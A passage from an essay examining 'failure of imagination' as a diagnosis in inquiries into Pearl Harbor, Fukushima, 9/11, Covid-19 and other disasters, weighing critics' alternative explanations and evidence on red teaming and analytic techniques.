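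Washington also had an unusually good source of intelligence. According to an intelligence study in the files of the CIA (1946), the army and navy, under the code name Magic, were decoding messages between Tokyo and its diplomats, and Congress's investigators praised the work highly. To protect the secret, officials showed the decoded messages to very few people. The investigators accepted that some secrecy was necessary but thought it had gone too far. *An Analysis of Failure*, Jensen's comparison of the Pearl Harbor, 9/11 and Hurricane Katrina inquiries, quotes the investigators' complaint that intelligence and planning staff never questioned the significance of several messages from Tokyo to Honolulu that autumn.

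The committee wrote that nothing can replace "imagination and resourcefulness" in the people who supervise others or handle intelligence. This is one of 25 principles it drew up for running the armed services, along with others on sharing information, official jealousy and checking that people have carried out their orders. The committee was describing a quality that good officials need, and its explanation of the surprise was more specific.

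According to that explanation, as Jensen quotes it, officials had sorted Japan's possible moves into "probabilities" and "possibilities". Everyone admitted that an attack on Pearl Harbor was possible, but they thought a move to the south was probable, so they watched for that and took few effective precautions at Pearl Harbor. The committee called this being "blinded by the self-evident". Japan did move south, attacking Malaya and the Philippines at almost the same time as Pearl Harbor, but the officials had mistakenly treated the two moves as alternatives when Japan could make both. Asking Schelling's question, how likely the attack was if war came, would have exposed the mistake without requiring anyone to think of a new danger.

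The committee considered the failure to follow up orders perhaps the most serious administrative shortcoming. On 27 November 1941 the Navy Department sent Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet's commander, a "war warning" and told him to deploy defensively. He did very little, and nobody in Washington checked. The majority concluded that the commanders in Hawaii had made errors of judgement but had not been derelict in their duty. Senators Homer Ferguson and Owen Brewster disagreed and laid more blame on Washington.

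Israel's army had a much more detailed description of the attack it suffered in 2023. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in the New York Times (*Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago*, 2023) that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas battle plan of about 40 pages, which it called Jericho Wall. The plan called for an opening barrage of rockets, drones to knock out the cameras and automatic guns along the border, and then a mass crossing by gunmen on paragliders, on motorcycles and on foot. Hamas followed it closely on 7 October.

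Israeli officers had read Hamas's attack plan and decided that the group could not carry it out. In July 2023 an analyst in the army's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas training exercise matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but called the scenario "totally imaginative". He evidently saw that as a reason to set it aside, although she had based it on Hamas's own plan and exercise.

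The Israeli army's investigators reported in 2025 that commanders had believed Hamas was deterred and preferred quiet in Gaza. In their worst-case scenario, planners expected a ground attack at up to eight points on the border, but Hamas had more than 60 routes. A panel of retired officers under General Sami Turgeman, which reviewed the investigations that November, found that the army had failed to raise the alarm despite having exceptionally good information. The commanders' reasoning resembles the FAA's reasoning about suicide hijacking, in which a mistaken belief about the enemy's aims made an accurate scenario look unrealistic. However, the army was investigating itself and did not examine political leaders' decisions, so its account of the causes is incomplete.

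### The 15-metre wave

Officials had to guess at an enemy's intentions before the attacks on Pearl Harbor and Israel, whereas the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had calculated how high a tsunami might be at its Fukushima Dai-ichi plant. The *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) of the cabinet's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations describes how the estimates changed. Regulators licensed the plant between 1966 and 1972 on the assumption that no tsunami would exceed 3.1 metres, the highest wave observed at a port 40 kilometres to the south after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. In 2002 TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres, and later to 6.1, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The method relied on historical tsunamis that had left reliable traces of their height, and ignored prehistoric ones.

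In 2008 TEPCO's new calculations showed that a tsunami at the plant could exceed 15 metres. Another calculation, based on a model of a tsunami in the year 869, gave a height of more than 9 metres. The company took no concrete measures there in response to either. On 11 March 2011 the tsunami exceeded 15 metres, nearly all the plant's power failed, and the reactors lost their cooling. More than 110,000 people had to leave their homes.

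TEPCO had reasons for not acting. Its engineers had produced the higher figure by moving the source of a tsunami from off the Sanriku coast, about 200 kilometres to the north, to the sea off Fukushima, so the company regarded the result as hypothetical. It considered the 9-metre figure unreliable because the researchers had not yet settled their model of the 869 tsunami. These were fair reasons to doubt the two estimates, but they were not evidence that 6.1 metres was safe. That figure came from a short historical record, and TEPCO accepted it while demanding better evidence for the higher ones.

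The cabinet's investigators thought that TEPCO should have acted despite the uncertainty. They argued that few tsunamis have left records good enough to study closely, and that one far above the design height could disable many safety systems at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. As an invented example, suppose a plant has three power supplies, each of which fails in one emergency in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together in one emergency in a million. But if a single wave can flood all three, losing them all is at least as likely as such a wave. An engineer who treats the failures as independent will therefore badly underestimate the danger.

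TEPCO gave its calculations to the regulator, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, in August and September 2009 and again in March 2011, but the agency did not ask for any specific measures.

Officials and the company said afterwards that the tsunami had been "beyond assumptions". The cabinet inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) gives two meanings for the expression. It can describe an event that nobody could have predicted even with the most advanced knowledge, or one that planners knew of but excluded because money was limited and they judged it improbable. The summary concludes that the tsunami was clearly the second kind. It grants that the government's decisions had been "reasonable to a certain extent" by the ordinary logic of administration, but says that nobody could learn anything from the disaster if the discussion ended there.

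They then wrote that TEPCO had "lacked a sense of urgency and imagination" about major tsunamis. TEPCO had calculated the wave almost exactly, but the criticism makes sense if it refers to what would happen next. Nobody at the company seems to have thought through what the water would do inside the plant. TEPCO had not trained its staff for a total blackout, and it had no manual for restoring power and instruments after one, or for venting the reactors' containment vessels to relieve the pressure inside. It had not planned to inject water with fire engines, so workers had to improvise. The on-site phones stopped working when the power failed. The inquiry's chairman, Yotaro Hatamura, traced the accident to a single assumption, that a long blackout "will not happen".

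The government's planners had left similar gaps. They had put the emergency response centre about five kilometres from the plant without fitting air filters, although staff would need to work there during a release of radiation. Another ministry had pointed out the problem in February 2009. The planners had also not planned for an earthquake causing a nuclear accident, so the centre lost its communications and ran short of food, water and fuel. The nuclear agency had begun to study such combined disasters, but the question reached the national disaster council only three days before the earthquake.

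Parliament's commission, under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, was harsher. In July 2012 it called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The International House of Japan (2026) cites two American reports on the accident. In one, the US nuclear operators' association suggested that TEPCO might have coped better if it had encouraged people to question assumptions. In the other, the US National Academy of Sciences called the lack of a strong safety culture an important contributing factor.

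These diagnoses are compatible, but they lead to different remedies. A good exercise might have helped if TEPCO's engineers had failed to picture a blackout, but if the company and its regulator preferred not to know, they would have filed the results without acting on them. In 2011 the cabinet's investigators had described an incentive of this sort, writing that people can resist proposals to make a plant safer because they see them as an admission that past practice was unsafe. In those circumstances, a more vivid description of the danger could make managers more defensive.

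The cabinet's investigators also recommended that officials exercise their imagination by putting themselves and their families in the position of local residents and working through everything that might happen to them in the worst case. This could reveal missing buses or an unusable evacuation centre, which a calculation of wave height would not. The investigators also wanted the authorities to take a new approach to any very destructive disaster "regardless of its probability of occurrence". That is harder to carry out, because nobody can prepare fully for every catastrophe that can be described. The investigators had acknowledged in 2011 that nothing can be planned or built without assumptions.

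### Measures agreed but not carried out

A car bomb at Norway's government offices had featured in threat assessments, safety analyses and exercises for years before one exploded there in July 2011. But the commissioners who investigated wrote that "hardly anyone could have imagined" the second attack that afternoon, on the youth camp at Utøya.

The bombing is a clear example of a danger that people had described and accepted. The commissioners concluded that the authorities could have prevented it by implementing "already adopted security measures", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Norway panel slams police response to Breivik attacks*. One was to close Grubbegata, the street that ran through the government complex. On the 22 July Centre's *The Gjørv Report* page, Jens Stoltenberg, then prime minister, summarises the finding: "Grubbegata street should have been closed. It was not." More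 imagination would have done little to help, because officials had already decided to close the street, and a barrier would have worked against any vehicle, regardless of who was driving or why.

Whether the Utøya massacre was imaginable depends on how specific the prediction had to be. No one had pictured an attack on that island or that camp. But the 22 July Commission pointed out that an armed man shooting adolescents was conceivable in Norway after repeated school massacres abroad, and that by 2012 every police district was training for such an attack. The police did not need to predict the location to have working alarms, radios and boats. The commission concluded that the police could have stopped the killer earlier that day. The final chapter of its report is mainly about learning from exercises, carrying out plans, coordination, technology and leadership.

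The commissioners were also unusually explicit about hindsight. They tried to reconstruct what each person knew when making a decision and which alternatives that person had rejected, but thought it naive to expect to avoid hindsight entirely. They also asked whether slightly different circumstances would have changed the outcome significantly. If so, luck may have mattered more than the quality of the system; otherwise, the system probably had a weakness that existed before the attack and would have shown up in other attacks.

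In Britain, the Covid-19 Inquiry found that the government had planned for the wrong pandemic. Ministers and officials had long expected influenza. In October 2016 they rehearsed a severe outbreak in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's preparations could not meet the extreme demands of such an outbreak. In February of that year, health officials had held a smaller exercise, Alice, about an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome, a disease caused by a coronavirus. They discussed quarantine, self-isolation and what Britain might learn from South Korea's outbreak the year before.

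The government had therefore imagined an enormous pandemic and a new coronavirus, but largely as separate events. Its public *National Risk Register* of 2017 estimated that pandemic influenza might kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, and an emerging infectious disease up to 100. Covid-19 was an emerging disease with a death toll in the range expected for influenza. The estimate for emerging diseases was too low to justify much preparation, and the strategy for a pandemic of Covid-19's scale had been designed for influenza.

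Baroness Hallett, who chaired the inquiry, also criticised the government's only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011 and was mainly about coping with the effects of a disease, with too little on preventing its spread. She found that responsibility lay with a confusing number of bodies, that ministers had heard too narrow a range of advice, and that their advisers were prone to groupthink. She recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and regular use of red teams, which could have questioned the assumption about influenza. The experience of Cygnus suggests that exercises will achieve less unless someone has the money and the duty to fix the weaknesses they reveal.

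### The phrase after 9/11

The 9/11 Commission made the phrase "failure of imagination" familiar, and politicians and investigators have since applied it to quite different problems. Before the January 6 attack on the Capitol, agencies had little need to imagine a scenario, because people were publishing their intentions. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI, Homeland Security ignored huge amount of intelligence before Jan. 6 riot* (2023) describes a tip the FBI received in December 2020 that members of the Proud Boys, a far-right group, were coming to Washington and that their "plan is to literally kill people". The agencies also knew of many social media posts urging supporters of President Trump to come armed, storm the building or burn it down.

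Senator Gary Peters, the Democrat who chaired the committee and ordered the review, told reporters that the breakdown was "largely a failure of imagination" to see such threats as credible. In the committee's press release, *Peters Report Finds Significant Intelligence Failures by FBI and DHS*, he called it a "shocking failure of imagination". ASIS International's *U.S. Agencies Failure of Imagination* gives imagination as only part of the explanation. The committee's majority staff conducted the review, and Lawfare's *Senate Report Details FBI, DHS Failures Prior to Jan. 6* quotes their more specific finding that the agencies had failed to "connect the public and nonpublic information they received".

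Peters, then, used "imagination" to mean willingness to believe. The staff's title, *Planned in Plain Sight*, suggests that the event was not hard to imagine. Federal agencies had identified domestic terrorism as the most persistent and lethal terrorist threat to the country. They did have one reasonable difficulty, which was that people make violent threats online all the time, and a post about burning down the Capitol is weak evidence that anybody will try. A tip that names a group, a place and an intention is stronger evidence, especially when Congress has already fixed the date. The agencies needed a way to tell such tips from ordinary online threats, and they could have developed one without imagining anything new.

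Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. The House of Representatives' 2006 report on it, *A Failure of Initiative*, describes 9/11 as a failure of imagination and Katrina as a failure of initiative. Jensen nevertheless lists "insufficient imagination" among the problems with Katrina. He bases this on congressional testimony that the homeland security secretary had declared the storm an "incident of national significance" rather than a "catastrophic event", so federal officials waited for the states to ask for help. One could as easily describe the same decision as a misjudgement of scale or a lack of initiative.

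Queen Elizabeth II asked why nobody had noticed the financial crisis coming. In a 2009 letter to her, the British Academy mainly blamed "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people" to understand the risks to the system as a whole.

### The disasters that did not happen

All these inquiries began with a disaster and searched backwards. Investigators working this way can find out whether somebody had described the event, but they learn very little about how much attention the description deserved. In an invented example, an agency receives 1,000 vivid and reasonably detailed warnings in ten years, and four of the events happen. Investigators will find a warning in the files for each of the four, and the agency will appear to have ignored warnings that were always right, when only one in 250 was. To judge the officials fairly, investigators would have to examine the other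 996 warnings and see whether anything had distinguished the four at the time.

A warning with one chance in 250 of being right may still justify closing a street or moving a generator upstairs, because the precaution is minor and the damage would be enormous. But it would be foolish to evacuate a city for every such warning. Inquiries seldom work out what it would have taken to respond to every warning that looked equally good, and without that estimate it is hard to say which ones a sensible official should have acted on.

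The method also misses institutions that imagined a disaster and prevented it. The Onagawa nuclear power station was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Dai-ichi. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it nearly 15 metres above sea level after an engineer, Yanosuke Hirai, argued for protection against rare, very large tsunamis. The wave there reached about 13 metres, and the reactors shut down safely. Onagawa is good evidence that imagining a disaster can help if someone builds the protection, but parliaments rarely hold inquiries into disasters that were prevented.

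Investigators can sometimes supply part of the missing comparison. The cabinet's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations also looked at the neighbouring Dai-ni plant, which the same company operated and the same tsunami struck. Workers at Dai-ni generally checked that another way of pumping water into a reactor worked before they switched to it. At Dai-ichi's Unit 3, operators shut down the existing pump without a replacement ready, and the reactor went without water for more than six hours. Dai-ni had kept some outside power, which made the work there much easier, but the committee took this into account and still judged the response at Dai-ichi inappropriate. The comparison is better evidence of how people handled the emergency than of whether they had imagined it.

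Britain's review of its response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic is a rare example of an official review held after the worst case did not happen. In July 2009 the government's planning figure for a reasonable worst case was 65,000 deaths, but the pandemic killed 457 people in Britain. Dame Deirdre Hine, who led the review, concluded in 2010 that the response had been proportionate and effective, given what ministers had known when they ordered the vaccines.

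## Arguments that imagination was the wrong diagnosis

Investigators who work backwards from a disaster will nearly always find the warning that came true. Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge, thought this kind of hindsight had misled the 9/11 commissioners. In his August 2004 review of their report for the *New York Times*, he objected to their remark that Presidents Clinton and Bush had received only a narrow and unimaginative menu of options against al Qaeda. *Institutionalizing Imagination* (Miller, 2015) quotes him calling this "hindsight wisdom at its most fatuous". Posner thought the options had been varied and imaginative, but that political or operational obstacles had ruled them all out.

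### Thousands of possible attacks

Posner's remark concerned ways of striking at al Qaeda, but the hindsight objection is stronger when applied to al Qaeda's ways of striking at the United States. A planner in 1999 could have listed thousands of possible attacks, from truck bombs to poisoned reservoirs, and would have had no reason to single out one using four airliners on one morning. The planner would also have had far too much to read. According to the political scientist Amy Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007), US intelligence officials intercept several million telephone conversations every day. Posner took his criticism further in a 2005 book. According to Anderson's summary in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), he concluded that there are strong limits on what anyone can do to prevent serious surprise attacks, and that the United States has probably reached them.

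The best reply is that planners don't have to pick the right scenario, because one defence can work against many scenarios. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner's list has 1,000 scenarios and 60 of them begin with somebody forcing their way into a cockpit. Nobody can say which of the 60, if any, will happen, but a stronger door helps against all of them. Giving border officials a list of known al Qaeda members to turn away would help against many more.

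This reply works only for precautions that are fairly inexpensive and widely useful. Richard Clarke's plan to put missiles around the Capitol would have helped in a few scenarios, and it risked shooting down an innocent airliner over a city. Posner's pessimism is reasonable about the missiles, but much less so about the doors.

### The warnings that leaders had received

Paul Pillar, head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center until 1999, argued in a 2006 article that the Commission's history understated the strategic warnings intelligence officers gave before the attacks. These are warnings to leaders that an enemy intends to do serious harm and may be able to, as opposed to tactical warnings about when, where or how. The commissioners had already criticised Pillar's book for playing down "catastrophic" terrorism.

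There is good evidence that leaders had strategic warning. Zegart notes that CIA director George Tenet told Congress publicly in three consecutive years that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike major blows against American targets. In a December 1998 memo, he declared that the United States was at war with al Qaeda. If analysts conveyed the danger and politicians did little, the failure was one of policy. The political scientist Stephen Marrin took this position in the title of a 2011 article listed by H-Diplo/ISSF, "The 9/11 Terrorist Attacks: A Failure of Policy Not Strategic Intelligence Analysis".

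Pillar was defending his former office, which doesn't make him wrong. But the commissioners could answer that the agencies completed no full national estimate on terrorism after 1997, and that a director can call an enemy dangerous without giving a president any idea how many people might die. They had also blamed leaders for not understanding the gravity of the threat, so the failure Pillar describes is close to the one they called a failure of imagination. His history is a stronger argument against the idea that reorganising the intelligence agencies would fix that failure.

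Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, challenges the habit of classing each warning as a success or a failure. The record before September 2001 is a good example of the problem, because the agencies warned well of al Qaeda's intentions but gave almost no warning of its method.

### Agencies built for the Cold War

Zegart reduced the problem of hindsight by relying on documents from before the attacks. Between 1991 and 2001, commissions, think tanks and government bodies published a dozen major unclassified studies of US intelligence and counterterrorism. They made more than 500 recommendations, of which 340 concerned the CIA, the FBI and the other intelligence agencies. Zegart found that the government fully implemented 35 of the 340 and took no action on 268. The recommendations concentrated on the same few weaknesses that investigators found again after the attacks.

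She argues that the agencies had not adapted to the end of the Cold War. Their staff resisted unfamiliar tasks and technology, the agencies rewarded people for staying within their own agency, and nobody had the power to match money to priorities across all of them. The FBI made terrorism its top priority in 1998, but three years later only 6 per cent of its personnel worked on it, and new agents got more time for vacation than for counterterrorism training. The CIA had five analysts assigned to bin Laden on 11 September.

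Her best example is Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers of the plane that hit the Pentagon. In January 2000 the CIA watched him attend an al Qaeda meeting in Malaysia. Its officers had his photograph, full name and passport number, and knew he held a multiple-entry US visa. They did not put him on the State Department's watch list until 23 August 2001. By then he had entered the country, obtained a California identity card in his real name and taken flying lessons. The agency had no training programme or settled procedure for watch-listing terrorists. One employee told congressional investigators that he thought it "not incumbent" even on the CIA's special bin Laden unit to add names to the list.

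A clerk following a rule could have put al-Mihdhar on a watchlist without imagining a suicide hijacking. By Zegart's count, the CIA missed 11 opportunities to penetrate and possibly disrupt the plot, and the FBI missed 12. Stopping one man at the border might have led the plotters to replace him. Even so, most readers of her chapter will doubt that more vivid scenarios were what these agencies needed.

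A good reply to Amy Zegart is that the many ignored recommendations show that the agencies resisted reform, but not how much any given reform would have helped. The political scientists Joshua Rovner and Austin Long debated the matter with her in *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006), where they refer to the agencies' "apparent failure" to adapt. Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, gives a counterexample in the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008). Within months of the World Trade Center bombing in February 1993, the same agencies that had failed to prevent it shifted their attention and, without any change in structure, broke up a plot to bomb the United Nations headquarters, two road tunnels and other New York landmarks.

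A defender of the Commission could also accept everything Zegart says, because the commissioners wanted imagination to become a bureaucratic routine, and the lack of a routine is an organisational fault. But if "imagination" covers a missing watch-list procedure, the term no longer distinguishes one cause from another.

### A diagnosis that names nobody

A finding of "failure of imagination" also has no culprit, since it is hard to discipline an official for missing something that hardly any colleagues thought of either. That suited a bipartisan commission reporting in an election year. In The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design*, Pillar complains that the commission's leaders gave priority to good relations with the victims' families and to preventing partisan splits. Posner, whom Anderson quotes, wrote of a "misguided quest for unanimity". Members of both parties could sign a finding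 about imagination more easily than one about a president. The commissioners may have liked the word for that reason, but that doesn't make the finding false.

Philip Zelikow, the 9/11 Commission's executive director, defends it in *The Twilight War*. He writes that the commissioners wanted above all to understand "what happened and why", whereas citizens are conditioned to judge public officials as good or bad. A former CIA officer who reviewed the Commission's report credited the commissioners with avoiding destructive finger-pointing.

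Zegart argues that blaming individuals also leads to the wrong remedies, and tests this claim against the strongest case for individual leadership. In December 1999 officials expected between five and fifteen attacks around the millennium celebrations. Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, met the heads of the agencies every day for a month, and no attack succeeded. Berger and Clarke both believed pressure from the top was the reason, and Clarke said Condoleezza Rice could have achieved the same in the summer of 2001.

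But the crucial break in December 1999 was the arrest of Ahmed Ressam, who was on his way to bomb Los Angeles airport. A customs inspector, Diana Dean, noticed him fidgeting as he drove off a ferry from Canada. She didn't recall anyone telling her to watch for terrorists, and customs records show no heightened alert. Word of the meetings in Washington had not reached her. Zegart's acknowledgements thank Rice as her doctoral adviser, which may make some readers sceptical, but the evidence here comes from customs records, Dean's own recollection and the Clinton administration's review of the episode.

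Zegart argues persuasively that replacing a few officials would not have repaired the agencies, but that is not a reason for inquiries to leave individuals out. Investigators can record who made a decision, what that person knew and what the alternatives were without morally condemning anyone. The 9/11 commissioners did this in much of their narrative, though the word "imagination" in their summary makes that easier to forget.

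### Informants, tips and a shop assistant

Most of these critics studied failures, as the Commission did, but Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares attacks that surprised the United States with others that it foresaw or foiled. Dahl concludes that prevention depends mainly on precise, tactical intelligence about a particular attack and on leaders who are willing to listen to it, rather than on more imagination or better analysis.

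Dahl's first case is Pearl Harbor, on which he disagrees with Roberta Wohlstetter. According to Burkett (2017), in *Constructing Cassandra*, Dahl thinks the difficulty was a lack of intelligence specific enough to give a tactical warning, rather than picking out the signals from the noise. A smaller attack on Hawaii a few months later illustrates his point. In a talk described on the website of START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, Dahl said that the navy codebreaker Joseph Rochefort had pieced together signs of a Japanese operation and warned his commanders. Rochefort had not fully broken the code and could not be sure, so they said there were no indications of an attack. Two Japanese aircraft then bombed Honolulu at night but did no harm. Rochefort had imagined the attack, but he had too little evidence to persuade anyone. Before the Battle of Midway that June,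 his unit had much more evidence, and Admiral Chester Nimitz acted on it.

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) compiles 176 unsuccessful terrorist plots against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. In 15 cases the attackers tried and failed, in nine they gave up, and in 24 the public record does not make the reason clear. Police, intelligence officers or other outsiders stopped the remaining 128. Dahl recorded what helped them in each case, often more than one factor.

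| What helped to stop the plot | Plots in the US (of 89) | Plots overseas (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents and tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intercepted calls, emails or internet activity | 11 | 6 |
| Chance encounters with police or other officials | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence or security operations overseas | 7 | 22 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
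| Threats the plotters made in public | 5 | 0 |

A typical case began in January 2006, when a group of men took a videotape to a Circuit City shop to have it copied to DVD. The shop assistant saw them on the tape firing what he thought were automatic rifles. He told his family, decided that it wasn't his job to judge whether the threat was real, and informed his managers and the police the next day. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months. It arrested the men in May 2007, when two of them tried to buy military rifles for a planned attack on the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey. Skill at imagining scenarios would have added little to this investigation. In Brookings testimony on the 9/11 Commission's findings, the witness made a similar, more general point, calling for more imagination in intelligence work but warning that such work also depends on good judgement,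 "walking the beat" and a sensible allocation of resources.

Dahl acknowledges that he counted only plots that failed, so he cannot say whether informants and tips were just as common in plots that succeeded. If police had also had an informant or a tip in three-quarters of the successful attacks, we could learn nothing from the 66 cases out of 89 about what works. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* describes a later project that compares foiled and completed plots, 121 of them in the United States between 1993 and 2017.

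Dahl's method also misses attacks that imagination helped deter. If a would-be hijacker hears about reinforced cockpit doors and gives up before telling anyone, no plot enters the data. The plots that do enter the data may be the ones that were easier to stop. Dahl remarked in 2008 that none of the recently disrupted plots represented al Qaeda's "first team", and disciplined attackers are less likely to make mistakes such as giving their training video to a shop assistant.

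Burkett, a historian at the CIA, observes that when leaders reject a warning, Dahl attributes it to unclear or unspecific intelligence. If every rejected warning counts as unclear, the claim that clear warnings work is true by definition. Dahl's answer was that a surprise attack does the same harm whether or not the analysts "called it right". Jamie Sculerati, reviewing *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, notes that military commanders are used to acting on uncertain information, whereas police officers want evidence that will stand up in court and may discard the rest. How precise a warning needs to be may therefore depend partly on who receives it.

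Precise intelligence also has to reach leaders who are receptive to it. News that agents had arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious flight-school student, was about as precise as anyone could hope for, but the people who received it had no reason to think it urgent. By contrast, Dahl credits the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center with making senior officials listen. Imagination might help make officials receptive without an attack first, by preparing them to see why a student pilot matters. If so, it complements the tip-offs that Dahl recommends. The commissioners' second and third steps, which concern indicators and collection, are a plan for obtaining such tip-offs.

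His advice is also better suited to terrorism than to other dangers. In *Warnings Unheeded, Again*, he finds the same pattern before Covid-19: general warnings, no specific intelligence until it was too late, and leaders who did not listen. By the time anyone has specific intelligence about a new virus, it is already infecting people, so a health ministry that waits for such intelligence will always start late.

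### How a perception becomes a category

Karl Weick, an organisational theorist, took the Commission's diagnosis more seriously than these critics did and tried to explain how such a failure happens. In his account, someone first notices something specific. People give it a name so they can discuss it, then put it in a category for which their organisation already has a procedure so they can act on it. At each stage, the observation becomes easier to share but less like what the first person saw.

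Weick noticed a small example in Clarke's Learjet exercise. Clarke had imagined an aircraft with explosives on board, whereas the hijackers used the aircraft itself as the explosive. An official guarding against Clarke's scenario would search luggage and cargo for bombs, but the hijackers did not need one. The category "hijacking" did more damage because it came with a procedure for bargaining over hostages.

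He saw a similar pattern in the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA's managers had come to treat it as a familiar maintenance problem.

Weick gives "failure of imagination" a more definite meaning than the Commission did. In his account, officials can have plenty of ideas and still fail because they lose the details that don't fit the category they have put a case in. This suggests a modest remedy: asking what is odd about a case before categorizing it. But that takes time, and a supervisor with hundreds of cases cannot treat each one as unique. Most hijackings and foam strikes that look ordinary turn out to be so.

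### The search for a remedy

If a lack of imagination was the most important failure, one would expect the Commission's proposals to address it. *The Perils of Shallow Theory* (Rovner and Long, 2005) criticizes the reasoning behind the reforms, as its title suggests. Of the Commission's 41 recommendations, the one that attracted the most attention was to create a national director above all the intelligence agencies. Schmitt, in *Truth to Power?*, counts perhaps half a dozen pages on intelligence analysis in a report of nearly 500. Miller, a literary scholar, is more generous and finds that each of the four main recommendations on intelligence parallels a skill of literary criticism. This interpretation is ingenious, but such parallels don't show that the recommendations would correct a failure of imagination.

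Pillar complains in The National Interest that the Commission's recommendations were disconnected from its narrative. Proposals for a national director had circulated for years before the attacks, so he argues that the idea did not come from anything the investigation uncovered. The proposal could still have suited the problem, but he also points out that the best-known lapses, over watch lists, came from careless use of existing procedures or from overwork, neither of which a new director would have fixed. After a passenger tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit in December 2009, critics again complained that nobody had connected the dots, and those they criticized now included the new director and a new National Counterterrorism Center.

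Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in December 2004, through the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. According to *Evolution of Intel Reform*, a history in the CIA's journal, the basic issues were how much central authority the system needed and where in the government to put it. An essay from the Hoover Institution concludes that the main reforms did not necessarily follow from the lessons of 9/11, though some were needed anyway.

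One short section of the act does come close to addressing the diagnosis. Section 1017 gave the new director 180 days to set up a process for ensuring that the agencies carry out alternative analysis, commonly called red-team analysis, "as appropriate". In this kind of analysis, someone other than the original analyst tests whether the same evidence could support a different conclusion.

The section applies only to the information and conclusions in intelligence products that analysts have already written, which would have limited its use before the attacks of 2001. If it had covered aviation officials, a red team could usefully have challenged their 1999 paper, which called suicide hijacking a last resort. But the CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon, so a reviewer there would have had nothing to dispute.

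The CIA had already created a group with more freedom. The day after the attacks, Tenet set up the Red Cell, a small team meant to think differently from other analysts. It began work more than a year before the Commission existed, so it did not result from the Commission's findings. Its members write short, speculative papers, often from a foreigner's point of view. In a 2010 paper published by WikiLeaks, they considered what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Most of the papers are secret, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether they have changed any decisions.

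Red teaming is one of the structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to protect analysts from their own assumptions. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, marks which evidence is inconsistent with which explanation, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. An aviation analyst in 1999 might have written "hijackers who want to bargain" and "hijackers who want to kill" across the top. The embassy bombings of 1998, after which al Qaeda made no demands, would have counted against the first.

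Showing that a structured analytic technique helps in general is much harder than finding examples in which it would have helped. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce, RAND Corporation, 2016) found that the agencies had made little systematic effort to evaluate the techniques, more than a decade after the reforms. In its small pilot review, intelligence papers that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications than papers that did not. This is some evidence that the techniques broaden analysts' thinking, though analysts may simply choose them for subjects where many outcomes already seem possible.

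Broader thinking need not be more accurate. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested this in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). They asked practising analysts to estimate the probabilities of several hypotheses from the same evidence. One group used the analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique they had recently been trained in, while the other used any method they liked. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. Correcting the estimates so that they added up properly, and then averaging those of several analysts, reduced the error substantially.

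The study is a fair test of whether the procedure helps people weigh explanations, and the result is discouraging. But it reveals little about imagination, because the researchers supplied the full list of hypotheses, so nobody had to think of a missing one.

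## Experiments on imagining an event before it happens

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested imagination more directly by asking people to picture an event and then measuring how their judgement of it changed.

### Carter, Ford and an invented disease

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments with undergraduates. In the first, run before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory. In the second, 93 students imagined that the previous season's champion college football team would have either a good or a bad year. Those who imagined a good year were more likely to predict an invitation to a major post-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the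 season record they predicted. Working out a record may have led the students to rely on what they knew about the team, or the effect may be fragile.

Earlier researchers had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem likelier, and thought this was because an explanation supplies causes. Carroll asked some of his students to explain the event as well as imagine it, and they answered no differently from students who only imagined it. He concluded that the students were using the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

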